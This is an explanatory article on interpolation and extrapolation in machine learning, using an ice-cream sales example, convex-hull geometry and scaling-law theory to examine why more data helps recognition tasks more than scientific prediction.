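# Interpolation and extrapolation in machine learning: why more data has served recognition tasks better than scientific prediction

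## What do interpolation and extrapolation mean in machine learning?

A machine learning model interpolates when it predicts for a case like those it learned from, and extrapolates when its examples do not cover the case. The terms come from numerical mathematics, where interpolation estimates a value between known values and extrapolation extends a curve past the last of them. In machine learning, they are used in a dispute about what more data can achieve. Some researchers argue that speech and image recognition need only interpolation, while scientific discovery needs extrapolation. Whether they are right depends partly on what the two terms mean, and people who use the terms disagree about that.

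The models discussed here are neural networks, which are mathematical functions with adjustable numbers called parameters. The largest networks have billions of them. A network turns one list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph, into another, such as the probabilities of "cat" and "not a cat". The input passes through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the incoming numbers by parameters, adds further parameters and applies a simple nonlinear function, most often one that replaces negative numbers with zero. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (Freeborn, 2026) describes the result as a surface made of flat patches joined together, and gives a small example in which 697 parameters produce a surface with a peak and a crater.

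To train a network, a program feeds it examples, each an input paired with the right output, measures the error in its answers, and repeatedly adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce that error. A low error on these examples isn't enough to show that the network will do well on new cases, since a network with enough parameters can memorize its training examples, even if their labels are random. Developers therefore measure the error on examples held out of training. These normally come from the same population of cases as the training examples. That population, with the frequency of each kind of case, is the training distribution, and its support is the set of cases it can produce. A held-out test of this sort measures how well a model does on new cases from the training distribution. An out-of-distribution test draws its cases from a different population.

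In an example with a single variable, an ice-cream seller has sales records for days between 70 and 90 degrees Fahrenheit and wants forecasts for 77 and 110 degrees. The seller sold 150 cones at 75 degrees and 175 at 80. Since 77 is three fifths of 75 plus two fifths of 80, the same mixture of the sales figures, 160, is a sensible guess. The records on either side limit how wrong it can be, as long as sales do not jump between neighbouring temperatures. No such mixture exists for 110. The seller can extend the line, and with 225 cones sold at 90 degrees, three times that figure minus twice the 80-degree figure gives 325. But a curve that flattens at 95 degrees, or one that collapses at 105 because people stay indoors, fits the records just as well.

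Choosing between those curves requires an assumption beyond the data. Researchers call the assumptions built into a model's design or training its inductive bias. The forecast for 77 degrees needs an assumption too. Ord (2024) points out in *Interpolation, Extrapolation, Hyperpolation* that infinitely many functions pass through any set of points, so interpolation and extrapolation both depend on a preference for smooth or simple functions. A mild preference for smoothness is enough to settle the forecast at 77 degrees but barely narrows it at 110.

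### The convex hull

With one variable, "between" is plain. With many, the usual substitute is the convex hull, the smallest region without dents that contains all the training points. For points on a line it is a segment, in a plane a polygon, in space a solid with flat faces. Formally, a point x lies in the hull of the training points x₁ to x_N if

x = λ₁x₁ + λ₂x₂ + … + λ_N x_N,

where no weight λ is negative and the weights add up to 1. The 77-degree day passes with weights 0.6 and 0.4. The 110-degree day equals 3 × 90 − 2 × 80, and although 3 and −2 add up to 1, one of them is negative. No other choice of weights does better.

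Engineers use the convex hull of the training data to decide which inputs a model should accept. *Data-driven Approach for Interpolation of Sparse Data* (2025) fits a statistical model to scattered measurements of subatomic particles and accepts only inputs inside the hull, because the model performed poorly beyond the range of the data. *An Extended Validity Domain for Constraint Learning* (2024) traces the same practice for neural networks to work by Courrieu in 1994.

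The convex hull definition of interpolation works with two or three variables, but a photograph has thousands. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021) argued in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* that on any dataset with more than about 100 dimensions, interpolation in this sense "almost surely never happens". A blog post of the same name by Ruis (2021) gives the intuition. If two variables each range from 0 to 3 and the training points mark out a square of side 1, a random new point has a one in 9 chance of landing in the square. In three dimensions the square becomes a cube and the chance falls to one in 27. In 20 dimensions it is about one in 3.5 billion.

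The theorem in the paper concerns N training points and one new point, all drawn uniformly at random from a ball in d dimensions. As d grows, the probability that the new point falls inside the hull of the training points tends to 1 if N is larger than 2^(d/2)/d, and to 0 if N is smaller. This threshold is about 51 examples at 20 dimensions and about 11 trillion at 100.

Fifty-one examples are far too few. In the paper's own experiments, only 12 to 52 percent of test images fell inside the hull of 50,000 training images in 20 dimensions. In a simulation from Ruis's post, a new random point in seven dimensions has an even chance of falling inside the hull at about 250 examples. The formula gives fewer than two, although enclosing any volume in seven dimensions takes at least eight points. Elsewhere, Balestriero and colleagues put the requirement on the order of 2^d, which is closer.

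The better count starts from a bound that Sidorov (2018) uses in *On the 1-convexity of random points in the d-dimensional spherical layer*: the hull of N points in a ball fills at most N/2^d of the ball's volume. For any point x in the hull, at least one of the N points, p, must reach at least as far as x in the direction of x from the centre, since otherwise the whole hull would fall short of x. The angle at x between the ball's centre and p is then at least a right angle, so x lies inside the smaller ball whose diameter runs from the centre to p. That smaller ball has at most half the radius of the large one, and therefore at most 1/2^d of its volume, so N such balls cover at most N/2^d of the large ball.

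For a new point to have an even chance of lying in the hull of the examples, there must be at least 2¹⁹ examples (about 524,000) in 20 dimensions and about 6 × 10²⁹ in 100. The smaller figure in the printed theorem is for the chance that at least one of the N points lies in the hull of the others. Any of the N points could do so, so this probability can reach N²/2^d, and it stays low only while N is well below 2^(d/2).

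Even this bound understates the number of examples needed. Chakraborti, Tkocz and Vritsiou (2020), in *A note on volume thresholds for random polytopes*, report that the exact threshold for a ball grows like d^(d/2), or about 10¹³ examples at 20 dimensions and 10¹⁰⁰ at 100. For points spread evenly through a cube, the threshold is about 2.14^d, or 4 million examples at 20 dimensions and 10³³ at 100. These formulas hold in the limit of large d, so the figures at 20 dimensions are rough. The error in the printed theorem doesn't undermine the conclusion Balestriero and colleagues drew from it, because a new point is even less likely to fall inside the hull than they said.

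### Images, and the curve that misses its own hull

Unlike random points in a ball, real images have a low intrinsic dimension, meaning that the number of independent ways in which they vary (lighting, pose, the shape of the object) is far below the number of pixels. A low intrinsic dimension is not enough to make new points likely to fall inside the hull. Balestriero and colleagues tested an extreme case, points from a one-dimensional curve that winds through a space of d dimensions, and found that the number of examples needed still rose exponentially with d. The number depended on the dimension of the smallest *flat* space that contains the data. When they placed the points in a flat four-dimensional slice, adding further dimensions around the slice did not change the number needed.

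They then tested three standard image collections: MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR (small colour photographs) and ImageNet (over a million larger ones). They reduced each image to a central patch or a shrunken copy, and counted the test images inside the hull of the training images. The share fell exponentially as they kept more pixel values, and it became negligible long before they reached the full image. It also fell quickly when they replaced the pixels with some of the 512 numbers that a trained network computes from an image. With 10 of those numbers, 90 to 95 percent of test images lay inside the hull. With 20, the share was 52 percent for MNIST, 21 percent for CIFAR and 26 percent for ImageNet, and with 30 it was 14, 0 and 1 percent.

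Yousefzadeh (2021), in *Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets*, found that every test image in MNIST and CIFAR-10 lies outside the convex hull of its training set. In CIFAR-10, the farthest test image is about 3,500 units from the hull. The hull is 13,621 units across, and two training images are 4,838 units apart on average. The distance to the hull is not negligible, but it is moderate and much smaller than the distance for random points. Yousefzadeh therefore distinguishes moderate extrapolation, which is outside the hull but within the scope of the training set, from extrapolation beyond that scope, such as using a shoe classifier to find tumours in a liver scan.

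Networks classify these images very well, so being outside the hull does not in itself make a prediction fail. Balestriero and colleagues concluded that the field needs a better geometric definition of interpolation and extrapolation. A reader could also draw the stronger conclusion that networks extrapolate all the time and do it well. Bonnasse-Gahot (2022) set out to refute that stronger conclusion in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*.

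Bonnasse-Gahot accepts the geometry but objects to the space in which the others applied it. If two training points lie on a circular arc, their hull is the straight chord joining them, so a new point partway along the arc falls outside the hull even though it lies between them on the arc. New points on a curved sheet can fall outside the hull of the training data in the same way. The question is whether a network's internal activations lie on such a sheet.

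Bonnasse-Gahot trained small networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10. In each network, the last hidden layer has 128 values, from which the network computes its answer. A second network, an autoencoder, compressed these values into 2, 4, 8 or 16 numbers and then rebuilt them. If the first network classified as well with the rebuilt values as with the originals, the compression had kept the information needed for classification. In a trial on artificial data with a known number of dimensions, this method recovered the right number. For the image networks, eight numbers were enough, and in some cases four. In that smaller space, nearly all test images lay inside the convex hull of the training images.

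This part of the reply proves less than it seems to. In eight dimensions the threshold for a ball is 8⁴, or 4,096 points, and each collection has about 50,000 training images, so a test image from the same population would fall inside the hull almost regardless of what the network had learned. The reply does answer Yousefzadeh, who saw "no trace" of a low-dimensional space because test images stayed outside the hull even in a layer of 64 values. A curved sheet inside those 64 dimensions would produce the same result.

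The 16-number bottleneck is more informative, because about half of the test images fell inside the hull and half outside, so Bonnasse-Gahot could compare them. Distance to the nearest training example predicted whether the network classified an image correctly. Images outside the hull but close to an example tended to be classified correctly, while those inside the hull but far from any example tended to be misclassified. Hull membership improved the prediction slightly in some set-ups, but not consistently. For some ways of measuring distance, the pattern broke down in the simplest networks on CIFAR-10, which classified poorly anyway. The evidence comes from small networks and two easy image collections, but it fits the older view that networks do well near their examples and worse away from them. Freeborn concludes that "both accounts are probably right" in this dispute, since most predictions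 fall outside the hull of the raw data but close to the curved sheet on which the data lie.

### Coverage

The more useful definition is therefore based on coverage, meaning how densely the training data fill the range of cases the model will be used on. Interpolation is prediction for a case that the training distribution covers, and extrapolation is prediction for a case that it does not. The publisher Manning's outline of a 2025 textbook by François Chollet and Matthew Watson describes the same idea as "interpolating over well-sampled, well-structured data manifolds", where a manifold is a curved sheet of the kind just described.

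A point can be covered even though it lies outside the hull, as with a photograph of a cat much like thousands of others. A point inside the hull can also lack coverage. If the ice-cream seller has records for 70 to 75 degrees and for 85 to 90 but none in between, then 80 degrees is inside the hull but not covered. *Everything all at once* (2025), a paper on exposure to mixtures of pesticides, warns of such regions inside the hull with little or no data.

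Coverage is a vaguer notion than the hull. It is a matter of degree, and its definition doesn't specify how dense the data must be. It also requires a measure of closeness, and raw pixels give a poor one. Yousefzadeh notes that moving a cat from one side of a picture to the other, or changing the background, shifts the image a long way in pixel space, even though the new image is just as ordinary.

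Whether a model is interpolating or extrapolating depends on how it receives its inputs, even when they are plain numbers. Freeborn recounts an experiment in which Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of deep learning, trained a small network to return whatever number it received, using only even numbers. It succeeded on other even numbers nearby and produced nonsense for odd ones. In binary, every even number ends in 0, so if a network receives numbers in that form, its training examples contain no information about what to do when the last digit is 1. Returning 7 then requires extrapolation, even though 7 lies between 6 and 8 on the number line.

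The main risk is circular reasoning. If "covered" means "whatever the model gets right", then the claim that models cannot extrapolate is true by definition. A fair test has to set the boundary before anyone sees the errors, for instance by holding out every day above 90 degrees, every event after a certain date or every member of some chemical family. These boundaries are somewhat arbitrary, and two researchers may choose different ones for the same data, so it helps to check exactly what any test of extrapolation held out.

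Confusingly, learning theory also calls a model "interpolating" if it fits its training data with zero or almost zero error, as in Belkin, Hsu and Mitra's *Overfitting or perfect fitting?* (2018). This usage describes how the model behaves on examples it has already seen, not where a new case lies relative to the training data.

### Three ways of being outside

A case can fall outside the training distribution because one of its values lies beyond the observed range, as with the 110-degree day or a storm stronger than any on record. Ord uses the term hyperpolation for situations where the data never varied in some direction at all. If every day in the seller's records was dry, the records contain no trend with rainfall to extend. Prediction is sometimes still possible if a simple law explains the slice that the data do show. Ord's example is the patch of light that a lamp throws on a wall.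 Its edge is a hyperbola, and the simplest shape with a hyperbola as its slice is a cone, so a viewer can work out from the wall alone where the light falls in the rest of the room. Other surfaces could have the same slice, so this prediction depends on preferring the simplest one.

New combinations of familiar parts are harder to spot because each part looks normal on its own. Krueger and colleagues (2020), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, cite an image recognizer that failed on cows on a beach because it had learned to rely on backgrounds such as grass, which usually accompany cows in photographs. It had no trouble with cows in general, but its data lacked cows on beaches. The number of combinations also grows quickly with the number of features. Six features with ten possible values each give a million combinations, so a dataset can show every value of every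 feature many times and still omit most of the combinations.

Finally, the inputs can stay the same while the law linking them to outputs changes. Suppose a rival opens across the street, and a 77-degree day now brings 90 customers instead of 160. The temperature is well inside the old range, but the distribution covers pairs of inputs and outputs, so it has changed. Krueger and colleagues use the standard terms covariate shift, for a change in the inputs alone, and concept shift, for a change in the relation between inputs and outputs. In one of their tests, a digit's colour predicts its label better than its shape does during training, and then the link between colour and label reverses. A model that learned to rely on colour then does worse than one that ignored it.

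Whether a change counts as a changed law or an unfamiliar input depends on which variables were recorded. If the seller had recorded the number of competitors each day, the rival's arrival would appear as a new value of a variable that had always been zero. Physicists reason this way when they attribute an apparent change in a law to a quantity they had not measured. Recording the variable would not make the forecast easier, because the seller could not learn a competitor's effect from records in which the number of competitors never changed.

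Krueger and colleagues state that generalizing to arbitrary new conditions is impossible, because every model fails under some set of conditions. A claim that a model extrapolates is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the direction, the distance, and what stays fixed.

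## Why is scientific prediction said to need extrapolation when speech recognition does not?

Arguments for treating science differently from speech recognition usually begin with the purpose of research, which is to find out what nobody knows yet. Anima Anandkumar's *How Do We Build AI to Push the Frontiers of Scientific Discovery?* (2026), an essay in the journal *Daedalus*, turns this into an argument about AI. Anandkumar, a computer scientist at Caltech who earlier directed AI research at NVIDIA, thinks that science is short of tests, not ideas. Experiments are slow and expensive, so an AI system that only proposes more hypotheses adds to the queue. To save experiments, its predictions have to be reliable for things nobody has measured. From there the argument goes:

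1. A discovery goes beyond the known examples.
2. Models that learn only from examples predict poorly outside their training distribution.
3. They are also usually overconfident there, so their errors are hard to spot.
4. More examples of what is already known do not bring the undiscovered cases into the training distribution.
5. Purely data-driven models are therefore an unreliable route to discovery, and their early successes may come from luck or from targets that lay close to the training data.

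Anandkumar leaves the fourth step mostly implicit, but the conclusion depends on it, because otherwise the remedy would be to collect more data. The essay instead proposes combining data with physical laws and symmetries, for instance in neural operators, which are networks that map one continuous function to another.

Evidence from image recognition supports the claim about overconfidence. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, note that it is easy to find inputs for which a network is "highly confident yet wrong". They tested an obvious safeguard, a model that learns how probable each input is and could flag the improbable ones. Models trained on photographs of dogs, trucks and other common objects assigned higher probability to pictures of house numbers than to photographs of those objects.

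Anandkumar says little about speech, but Kutz, Battaglia and colleagues (2025) discuss it in *Accelerating scientific discovery with the common task framework*, a proposal for shared tests. They write that "speech recognition, computer vision and autonomy are built upon interpolative data". They connect this to *The Bitter Lesson*, an essay by the AI researcher Richard Sutton, which they read as advice to collect data until a problem becomes interpolation, though the essay was mainly about computing power. Collecting more data suits speech because people will talk tomorrow much as they do today, and a developer who lacks recordings of some accent can make them.

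To illustrate extrapolation, Kutz and colleagues trained a small network on a wavy line with an upward slope, using points between 20 and 40 on the horizontal axis, and tested it from 0 to 50. They repeated the training 1,000 times from different random starting values. Every run fitted the training range about equally well, but the typical error over the whole range varied from about 29 to 185. Like the ice-cream seller's curves above 90 degrees, the networks diverged where they had no data. Scientific theories can extrapolate better. Kutz and colleagues point out that the laws of gravitation let people plan a moon landing before anyone had attempted one.

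### Four reasons why science might differ

Most of the speech a recognizer processes consists of ordinary sentences, so its average error is a good guide to its usefulness. A chemist looking for a better battery material needs one that beats every known material, which puts the target at the edge of the data in at least one respect. Searching for it adds another problem. If a model scores a million candidates and the chemist makes the top hundred, some will be good materials and others will have scores that are too high by mistake. The largest mistakes tend to occur where the data are thin, so a model with a small average error can still produce a poor shortlist. An explanatory theory can sometimes point directly to a target at the edge of the data. *Inductive Models for Artificial Intelligence Systems are Insufficient without Good Explanations* (2024) gives the example of general relativity,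 which predicted black holes before anyone had observed one.

The system under study may also change. Anandkumar's example is extreme weather in a much warmer climate, for which no observations exist. Speech also changes as new names and slang appear, but developers can record current speech, whereas the weather of 2080 cannot be observed yet.

Scientific examples are also few and costly. *Physics-Informed Machine Learning* (2022), a survey of the field, describes experimental data as sparse and noisy because experiments are expensive and instruments imperfect. Latent Space's *We have foundation models for language, not for physics*, an interview with Anandkumar, puts many open datasets in the physical sciences at tens or hundreds of thousands of examples, while a single detailed simulation can contain hundreds of billions of values. Scarcity is a different problem from extrapolation, though.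 The number of examples a model needs depends on how much the system really varies, and the same interview reports that a few thousand samples were enough to predict plasma disruptions in fusion reactors.

Finally, scientists often want to predict the effect of an intervention. Suppose the ice-cream seller has always charged more on hot days. A model trained on the seller's records and given only the price will correctly forecast higher sales on expensive days, as long as the seller keeps the habit. If the seller doubles the price on a cool day because of that forecast, the forecast will be wrong. Statisticians write p(sales | price) for the sales to expect on days when the price has a certain value, and p(sales | do(price)) for the sales to expect if the seller sets the price to that value regardless of the weather. More records of the old habit improve the estimate of the first but not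 the second. Speech recognition avoids the problem because transcribing a sentence does not change it.

More money would help with some of this, though not with the lack of data from the future. It would pay for more experiments in which researchers set the conditions themselves and can directly measure the effects of an intervention.

### The older dispute over big data

Scientists made a version of Anandkumar's argument a decade earlier, against the claim that large datasets make theory unnecessary. Chris Anderson, then editor of *Wired* magazine, had made that claim in a 2008 article, "The End of Theory". He wrote that with enough data, "the numbers speak for themselves", and that science can advance by finding correlations, without models of causes.

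Coveney, Dougherty and Highfield (2016), in *Big data need big theory too*, replied that machine learning algorithms only fit curves, so they might interpolate well but could not extrapolate beyond their training data. They cited Google Flu Trends, which estimated flu levels from web searches and overestimated the peak. They also doubted that interpolation always works. Heights measured at random points on a golf course give a fair picture of the slopes but will probably miss the holes. Drug molecules can pose the same problem, because a tiny change in structure can make a drug far more or less potent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Research and Big Data* makes a milder objection to Anderson, that no analysis starts from data alone because the assumptions programmers build into an algorithm shape what it learns.

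Succi and Coveney (2018), in *Big Data*, estimated how slowly error can shrink as data grows. The error in an average of N independent measurements normally shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, so halving it takes four times as many measurements. That rule assumes extreme values are rare, but they are common in turbulence and finance, where one event influences the next. For statistics that give extremes a lot of weight, they expect the error to shrink more like N^(−1/q), where q grows with that weight. With q = 8, halving the error takes 256 times as much data. This is a good reason to expect diminishing returns, but it applies inside the training distribution and doesn't show that models fail outside it.

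Some of these criticisms have not held up well. Succi and Coveney saw "absolutely no chance" for machine learning in calculating the electronic structure of molecules, because they expected too few solved examples to learn from any time soon. Researchers then produced many examples by running approximate quantum calculations. Models trained on these calculations now make it possible to simulate the motion of molecules at scales that were previously out of reach, as *AI for Scientific Discovery is a Social Problem* (2025) notes, although examples from the most accurate methods remain scarce. Coveney and colleagues had also remarked that nobody forecasts the weather by averaging past records for the same date, and that solving the equations of fluid flow works much better. They were right about averaging, but by Anandkumar's account, networks that learned from about forty years of records how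 one state of the atmosphere leads to the next now forecast more accurately than the equations do.

Succi has since softened his position. Hansen and Succi (2026), in *A new kind of science*, compare theories by the number of data points they explain per adjustable parameter. Newton's law of gravitation has one constant and explains the motion of both apples and moons, while large networks have more parameters than data points and so ought to fail on new data. Hansen and Succi accept that such networks often work anyway, and suggest that they find the few dimensions in which the data really vary. This concession is about overfitting, which concerns new cases from the same distribution, so it does not affect the dispute about extrapolation. Coveney's position has changed little. Coveney and Highfield (2025), in *AI Needs Physics More Than Physics Needs AI*, still maintain that reliability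 "collapses" on inputs outside the training distribution, and that developers have no easy way to measure a model's uncertainty there.

These critics also complain that the models explain nothing. Hansen and Succi deny that AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, has solved protein folding, because it predicts a protein's final shape but not the motion that leads to it. An explanation may be worth having for its own sake, but a model can predict well without one. In the 1990s Coveney himself used neural networks to predict, from the infrared spectra of cement powders, how long their slurries would take to thicken. The method became a commercial product, though Coveney and colleagues admit that they learned nothing from it about the mechanism.

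### Does the conclusion follow?

The weakest step in the argument is the assumption that whatever lies beyond the known examples also lies outside the training distribution. Test photographs are absent from the training set, yet networks classify most of them correctly. Similarly, a compound nobody has made may belong to a family that the data cover well. Coveney and colleagues describe a program that learned from about 4,000 attempts to make crystals of one family, the templated vanadium selenites, including many failures of the kind researchers normally leave unpublished. It then chose reaction conditions that produced crystals more reliably than the researchers' own choices. The argument requires discoveries to lie in regions the data do not cover, and only some do.

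Much useful science does not aim at discovery. A surrogate model, which imitates a slow simulation, is useful when engineers need thousands of answers or need one immediately. *Interpreting and generalizing deep learning in physics-based problems with functional linear models* (2023) recommends surrogates for these uses but reports that they usually fail to extrapolate. Surrogates can still lead to new designs. Anandkumar describes a medical catheter, designed with neural operators, that cut bacterial contamination by a factor of about a hundred and needed only one set of physical experiments for validation. The catheter's shape was new, but the model could learn from simulations how fluid flows and bacteria move inside it.

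Simulation also weakens the claim that more data cannot bring unseen cases into the training distribution. If scientists know the governing equations, they can compute what happens in conditions that nobody has observed and train a network on the results. The theory provides the extrapolation, and the network interpolates between the computed results. Coveney and colleagues could fairly cite this as support for theory. But simulations have limits, and a network trained on them has the same omissions. Anandkumar notes that solving Schrödinger's equation exactly for a molecule with about a hundred electrons would take longer than the age of the universe with current methods, and that global climate models are too coarse to represent clouds.

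Recognition systems also meet inputs that their training data cover poorly. Coveney and Highfield cite image recognition systems that worked less accurately for people from ethnic minorities, because lighter-skinned faces dominated the training sets. Unlike in climate prediction, developers can collect the missing data by photographing more people. Driving is harder to classify. Kutz and colleagues list autonomy among the successes of interpolation, but two of them, Nathan Kutz and Steven Brunton, had earlier co-written *A unified sparse optimization framework to learn parsimonious physics-informed models from data* (Champion, Zheng and colleagues, 2019), which says that autonomous systems meet changing environments and so need models that extrapolate.

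Interpolation isn't always the easier task, either. In *Common Task Framework For a Critical Evaluation of Scientific Machine Learning Algorithms*, a project that Kutz also led, Wyder, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) simulated the Lorenz equations, a small chaotic system, at three settings of one parameter. They then had models predict the system's behaviour at one setting between those three and another beyond them. A perfect prediction scores 100, and always predicting the average scored 57 at the in-between setting.

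| Method | Between the training settings | Beyond them |
|---|---|---|
| SINDy, which searches for a short equation that fits the data | 82 | 15 |
| LSTM, a network with a memory for sequences | 81 | 60 |
| Neural ODE, a network that learns rates of change | 31 | 88 |

The SINDy and LSTM results fit the argument, while the Neural ODE showed the opposite pattern. On a second chaotic system, the best scores were only 32 for settings between the training settings and 40 for settings beyond them. Wyder and colleagues deliberately kept the datasets small, and chaos eventually makes exact forecasts impossible, so these scores do not measure what large models can do. But they show that a new setting can be hard to predict even when it lies between familiar ones.

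The suggestion that early successes came from luck or closeness to the training data needs the most care, because anyone can apply it to any success after the fact. Anandkumar's own weather model, FourCastNet, learned from only about 50,000 samples and correctly predicted hurricanes, which are rare in its training data. The essay offers a third explanation, that hurricanes have a distinctive physical signature which a network can learn from a few cases. It also describes AI weather models as already "physics-informed", since their training records combine satellite observations with a physical model. If that is enough to make a model physics-informed, few scientific models are purely data-driven, and the claim that purely data-driven models fail applies to few models.

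A discovery goes beyond the known examples by definition, so no experiment can decide that part of the argument. The rest is empirical. Researchers can test whether models fail outside their training distribution by holding out a family of cases chosen in advance and comparing the error there with the error on ordinary test cases. They can also check whether predictions made with 90 percent confidence are right nine times in ten on the held-out cases. They can train on increasingly large datasets to see whether the held-out error falls along with the ordinary error or stays the same. Finally, they can study how often discoveries need extrapolation by measuring how far past discoveries lay from the data available at the time.

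## Why does more data reduce errors inside the training range but not outside it?

Extra examples from the same training distribution help mainly by filling gaps. A new case inside the range is then closer to a training example, while a case outside the range stays about as far from the data as before. This explains most of the difference, but for certain functions and models, the error outside the range also falls as data accumulate.

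### How fast the gaps close

If n examples are spaced evenly along a line of length 1, neighbours are about 1/n apart, so doubling the number of examples halves the gaps. In a square of side 1, each example occupies a smaller square of area 1/n with sides of n^(−1/2), so halving the gaps takes four times as many examples. In d dimensions, each example occupies a cell of volume 1/n with sides of n^(−1/d). Random examples are spaced less evenly, but the typical distance from a new case to the nearest example shrinks at the same rate.

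Turning that distance into an error takes assumptions. Suppose the true function never changes by more than K per unit of distance (mathematicians call such a function Lipschitz), and suppose the model obeys the same limit and reproduces its training examples exactly. Let r be the distance from a new case to the nearest example. Between those two points the truth changes by at most Kr, and so does the prediction. Truth and prediction are equal at the example, so at the new case

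error ≤ 2K × r, where r shrinks like n^(−1/d).

The ice-cream seller's problem has one dimension, temperature. If sales never change by more than 10 cones per degree, and the seller has a record for every degree, a new day's temperature is at most half a degree from a recorded one. Ignoring random differences between days of the same temperature, the error is at most 2 × 10 × 0.5 = 10 cones. With a record for every half degree, the maximum error drops to 5 cones.

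In d dimensions, halving the error takes 2^d times as many examples, which is 16 times at d = 4 and about 1,000 times at d = 10. Smoother functions take fewer examples to learn. If the slope also changes only gradually, a model can draw a straight line from one example to the next. Across a gap of width h, the line's error is at most Ch²/8, where C is the largest second derivative. Halving the gap cuts this error to a quarter, so with n examples the error shrinks like n^(−2/d).

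| Dimension d | Data needed to halve the error, if only the slope has a limit | Data needed, if the second derivative also has a limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 times | 1.4 times |
| 4 | 16 times | 4 times |
| 10 | 1,024 times | 32 times |
| 20 | about 1 million times | 1,024 times |

For image recognition, the relevant d is the intrinsic dimension of the images, which is much lower than the number of recorded values. If d were 3,072, the number of values in a CIFAR photograph, 2^d would have 925 digits and image recognition would be hopeless. *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning* (2021) reports tests of this with classifiers trained on real and artificial data. The number of examples the classifiers needed closely followed the intrinsic dimension, and the number of pixels had little effect.

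### How well the formula fits real networks

Error curves in speech and image recognition often follow power laws of this general shape. To explain them, Bahri, Dyer and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws*, distinguished two regimes. In the resolution-limited regime, a network has far more parameters than examples, and the spacing of the examples determines its error. Adding data lets the network make separate predictions for smaller regions of the space. In the variance-limited regime, examples far outnumber parameters. The network is then close to the best it can do at its size, and its error above that minimum shrinks like 1/n, whatever the dimension of the data.

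Bahri and colleagues prove the n^(−1/d) bound and then argue that real error usually falls faster. If a network approximates a smooth function with flat patches, its error shrinks like the square of the gap between training points. Its squared error, which developers often measure, then shrinks like the fourth power of the gap, which gives n^(−4/d). Bahri and colleagues tested this with a "teacher" network that generated artificial data with a known number of dimensions and "student" networks that learned from it. The measured exponents matched 4/d closely. On standard image collections, where they had to estimate the intrinsic dimension separately, the relationship was "less clear". Merging the 100 classes of one collection into fewer, broader ones left the exponent unchanged, whereas adding noise to the images changed the scaling strongly. Both results fit the idea that the exponent depends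 on how the inputs vary, since noise gives images new ways to vary and merging labels doesn't.

Other researchers use the formula in reverse to calculate a dimension from the curve. *Foundation Models for Discovery and Exploration in Chemical Space* (2025) reports an exponent of 0.54 for a chemistry model, which implies at least 7.4 dimensions. *The Hamilton-Jacobi Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) gives about 5.7 for language models with the best balance of size and data. But it divides 2 by the exponent, while Bahri and colleagues divide 4, which would give about 11 for the same curve. These numbers can't confirm the theory, because any exponent corresponds to some dimension. Testing the theory requires an independent estimate of the dimension, and that test gave the unclear result on the image collections.

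This explanation fits text less well, because sentences do not obviously fill a smooth space. *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) states that no earlier theory could predict the exponent for any modern language model. It derives the exponent from two measurable properties of text: how fast the correlation between words fades with distance, and how much more predictable the next word becomes as the context grows. The formula has no adjustable parameters, and it matched the curves of models trained from scratch on two text collections. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) describes power laws that appear even when the correlations in the data have no power-law structure. So power laws probably have several causes, and n^(−1/d) applies to smooth problems rather than to learning in general. All of these results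 concern test cases from the training distribution.

### A bound that stops falling

Now take a case at a fixed distance δ outside the support. However many examples the training distribution produces, none can be closer than δ. The best the nearest one can do is to approach the edge of the support, so r shrinks towards δ instead of towards zero, and the bound becomes roughly

error ≤ 2K × (δ + n^(−1/d)).

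As n grows, the second term in the brackets approaches zero and the bound approaches 2Kδ. The 110-degree day is 20 degrees beyond the seller's warmest record, so with a limit of 10 cones per degree, the bound approaches 2 × 10 × 20 = 400 cones. A million more records between 70 and 90 degrees would not lower it below 400.

The error could keep falling after the bound stops, because the bound might be loose. *Engression* (Shen and Meinshausen, 2023) addresses this by considering two functions that obey the slope limit and agree everywhere on the support. At distance δ from the support, the largest possible difference between them is exactly 2Kδ. From the seller's 225 cones at 90 degrees, one permitted curve rises to 425 at 110 degrees and another falls to 25, and both fit every possible record from below 90. Any forecast misses at least one of them by at least 200 cones. Without further assumptions,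 no learning method can guarantee a smaller error, however much data it has from that range.

Our assumptions about the functions determine how much two that agree inside the training range can differ outside it. Shen and Meinshausen find that straight-line functions cannot differ at all, since two lines that agree on a stretch agree everywhere, while functions known only to be increasing can differ without limit.

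As Adcock, Brugiapaglia and Wang (2026) note in *Into the danger zone*, many published guarantees for out-of-distribution tests limit the error on the new population to the error on the old one plus a penalty for the distance between the two. More data reduces the error on the old population but not the penalty.

### What networks do beyond their data

Many curves can fit the same data, and a network's inductive bias determines which one it follows outside that data. Most networks use ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. In a network with one input and a single hidden layer, each ReLU unit contributes a line with one bend, and the network adds these lines up. Inside the training range, training moves the bends to fit the data. Past the last bend, all the lines are straight, so their sum is too.

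The effect is easy to compute for y = x² using an idealised network that joins neighbouring, evenly spaced examples between −1 and 1 with straight lines and continues the last line past 1.

| Examples | Largest error between −1 and 1 | Prediction at 3 (the truth is 9) |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.01 | 4.6 |
| 101 | 0.0001 | 4.96 |
| 1,001 | 0.000001 | 4.996 |

The prediction at x = 3 approaches 5 because the tangent at x = 1 has slope 2 and reaches 1 + 2 × (3 − 1) = 5 there. The error inside the range falls by a factor of 10,000 between the first row and the last, while the error at 3 falls from 4.4 to just over 4. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) describes the same pattern in trained networks of fixed size that fit x² between −3 and 3. More data moved the straight pieces to better positions, but the outermost piece still continued in a straight line outside the range.

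In principle a network could still bend just outside its data, since it has no training examples there to penalise bending. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, showed that training makes this unlikely. They proved that the predictions of a ReLU network with one hidden layer, in an idealised setting with infinitely wide layers and tiny training steps, converge to a straight line along any direction from the origin, with a deviation that shrinks in inverse proportion to distance. In experiments with ordinary networks of various depths and widths, straight lines fitted to the predictions outside the data explained more than 99 percent of the variation. The networks failed to extrapolate quadratic, cosine and square-root functions.

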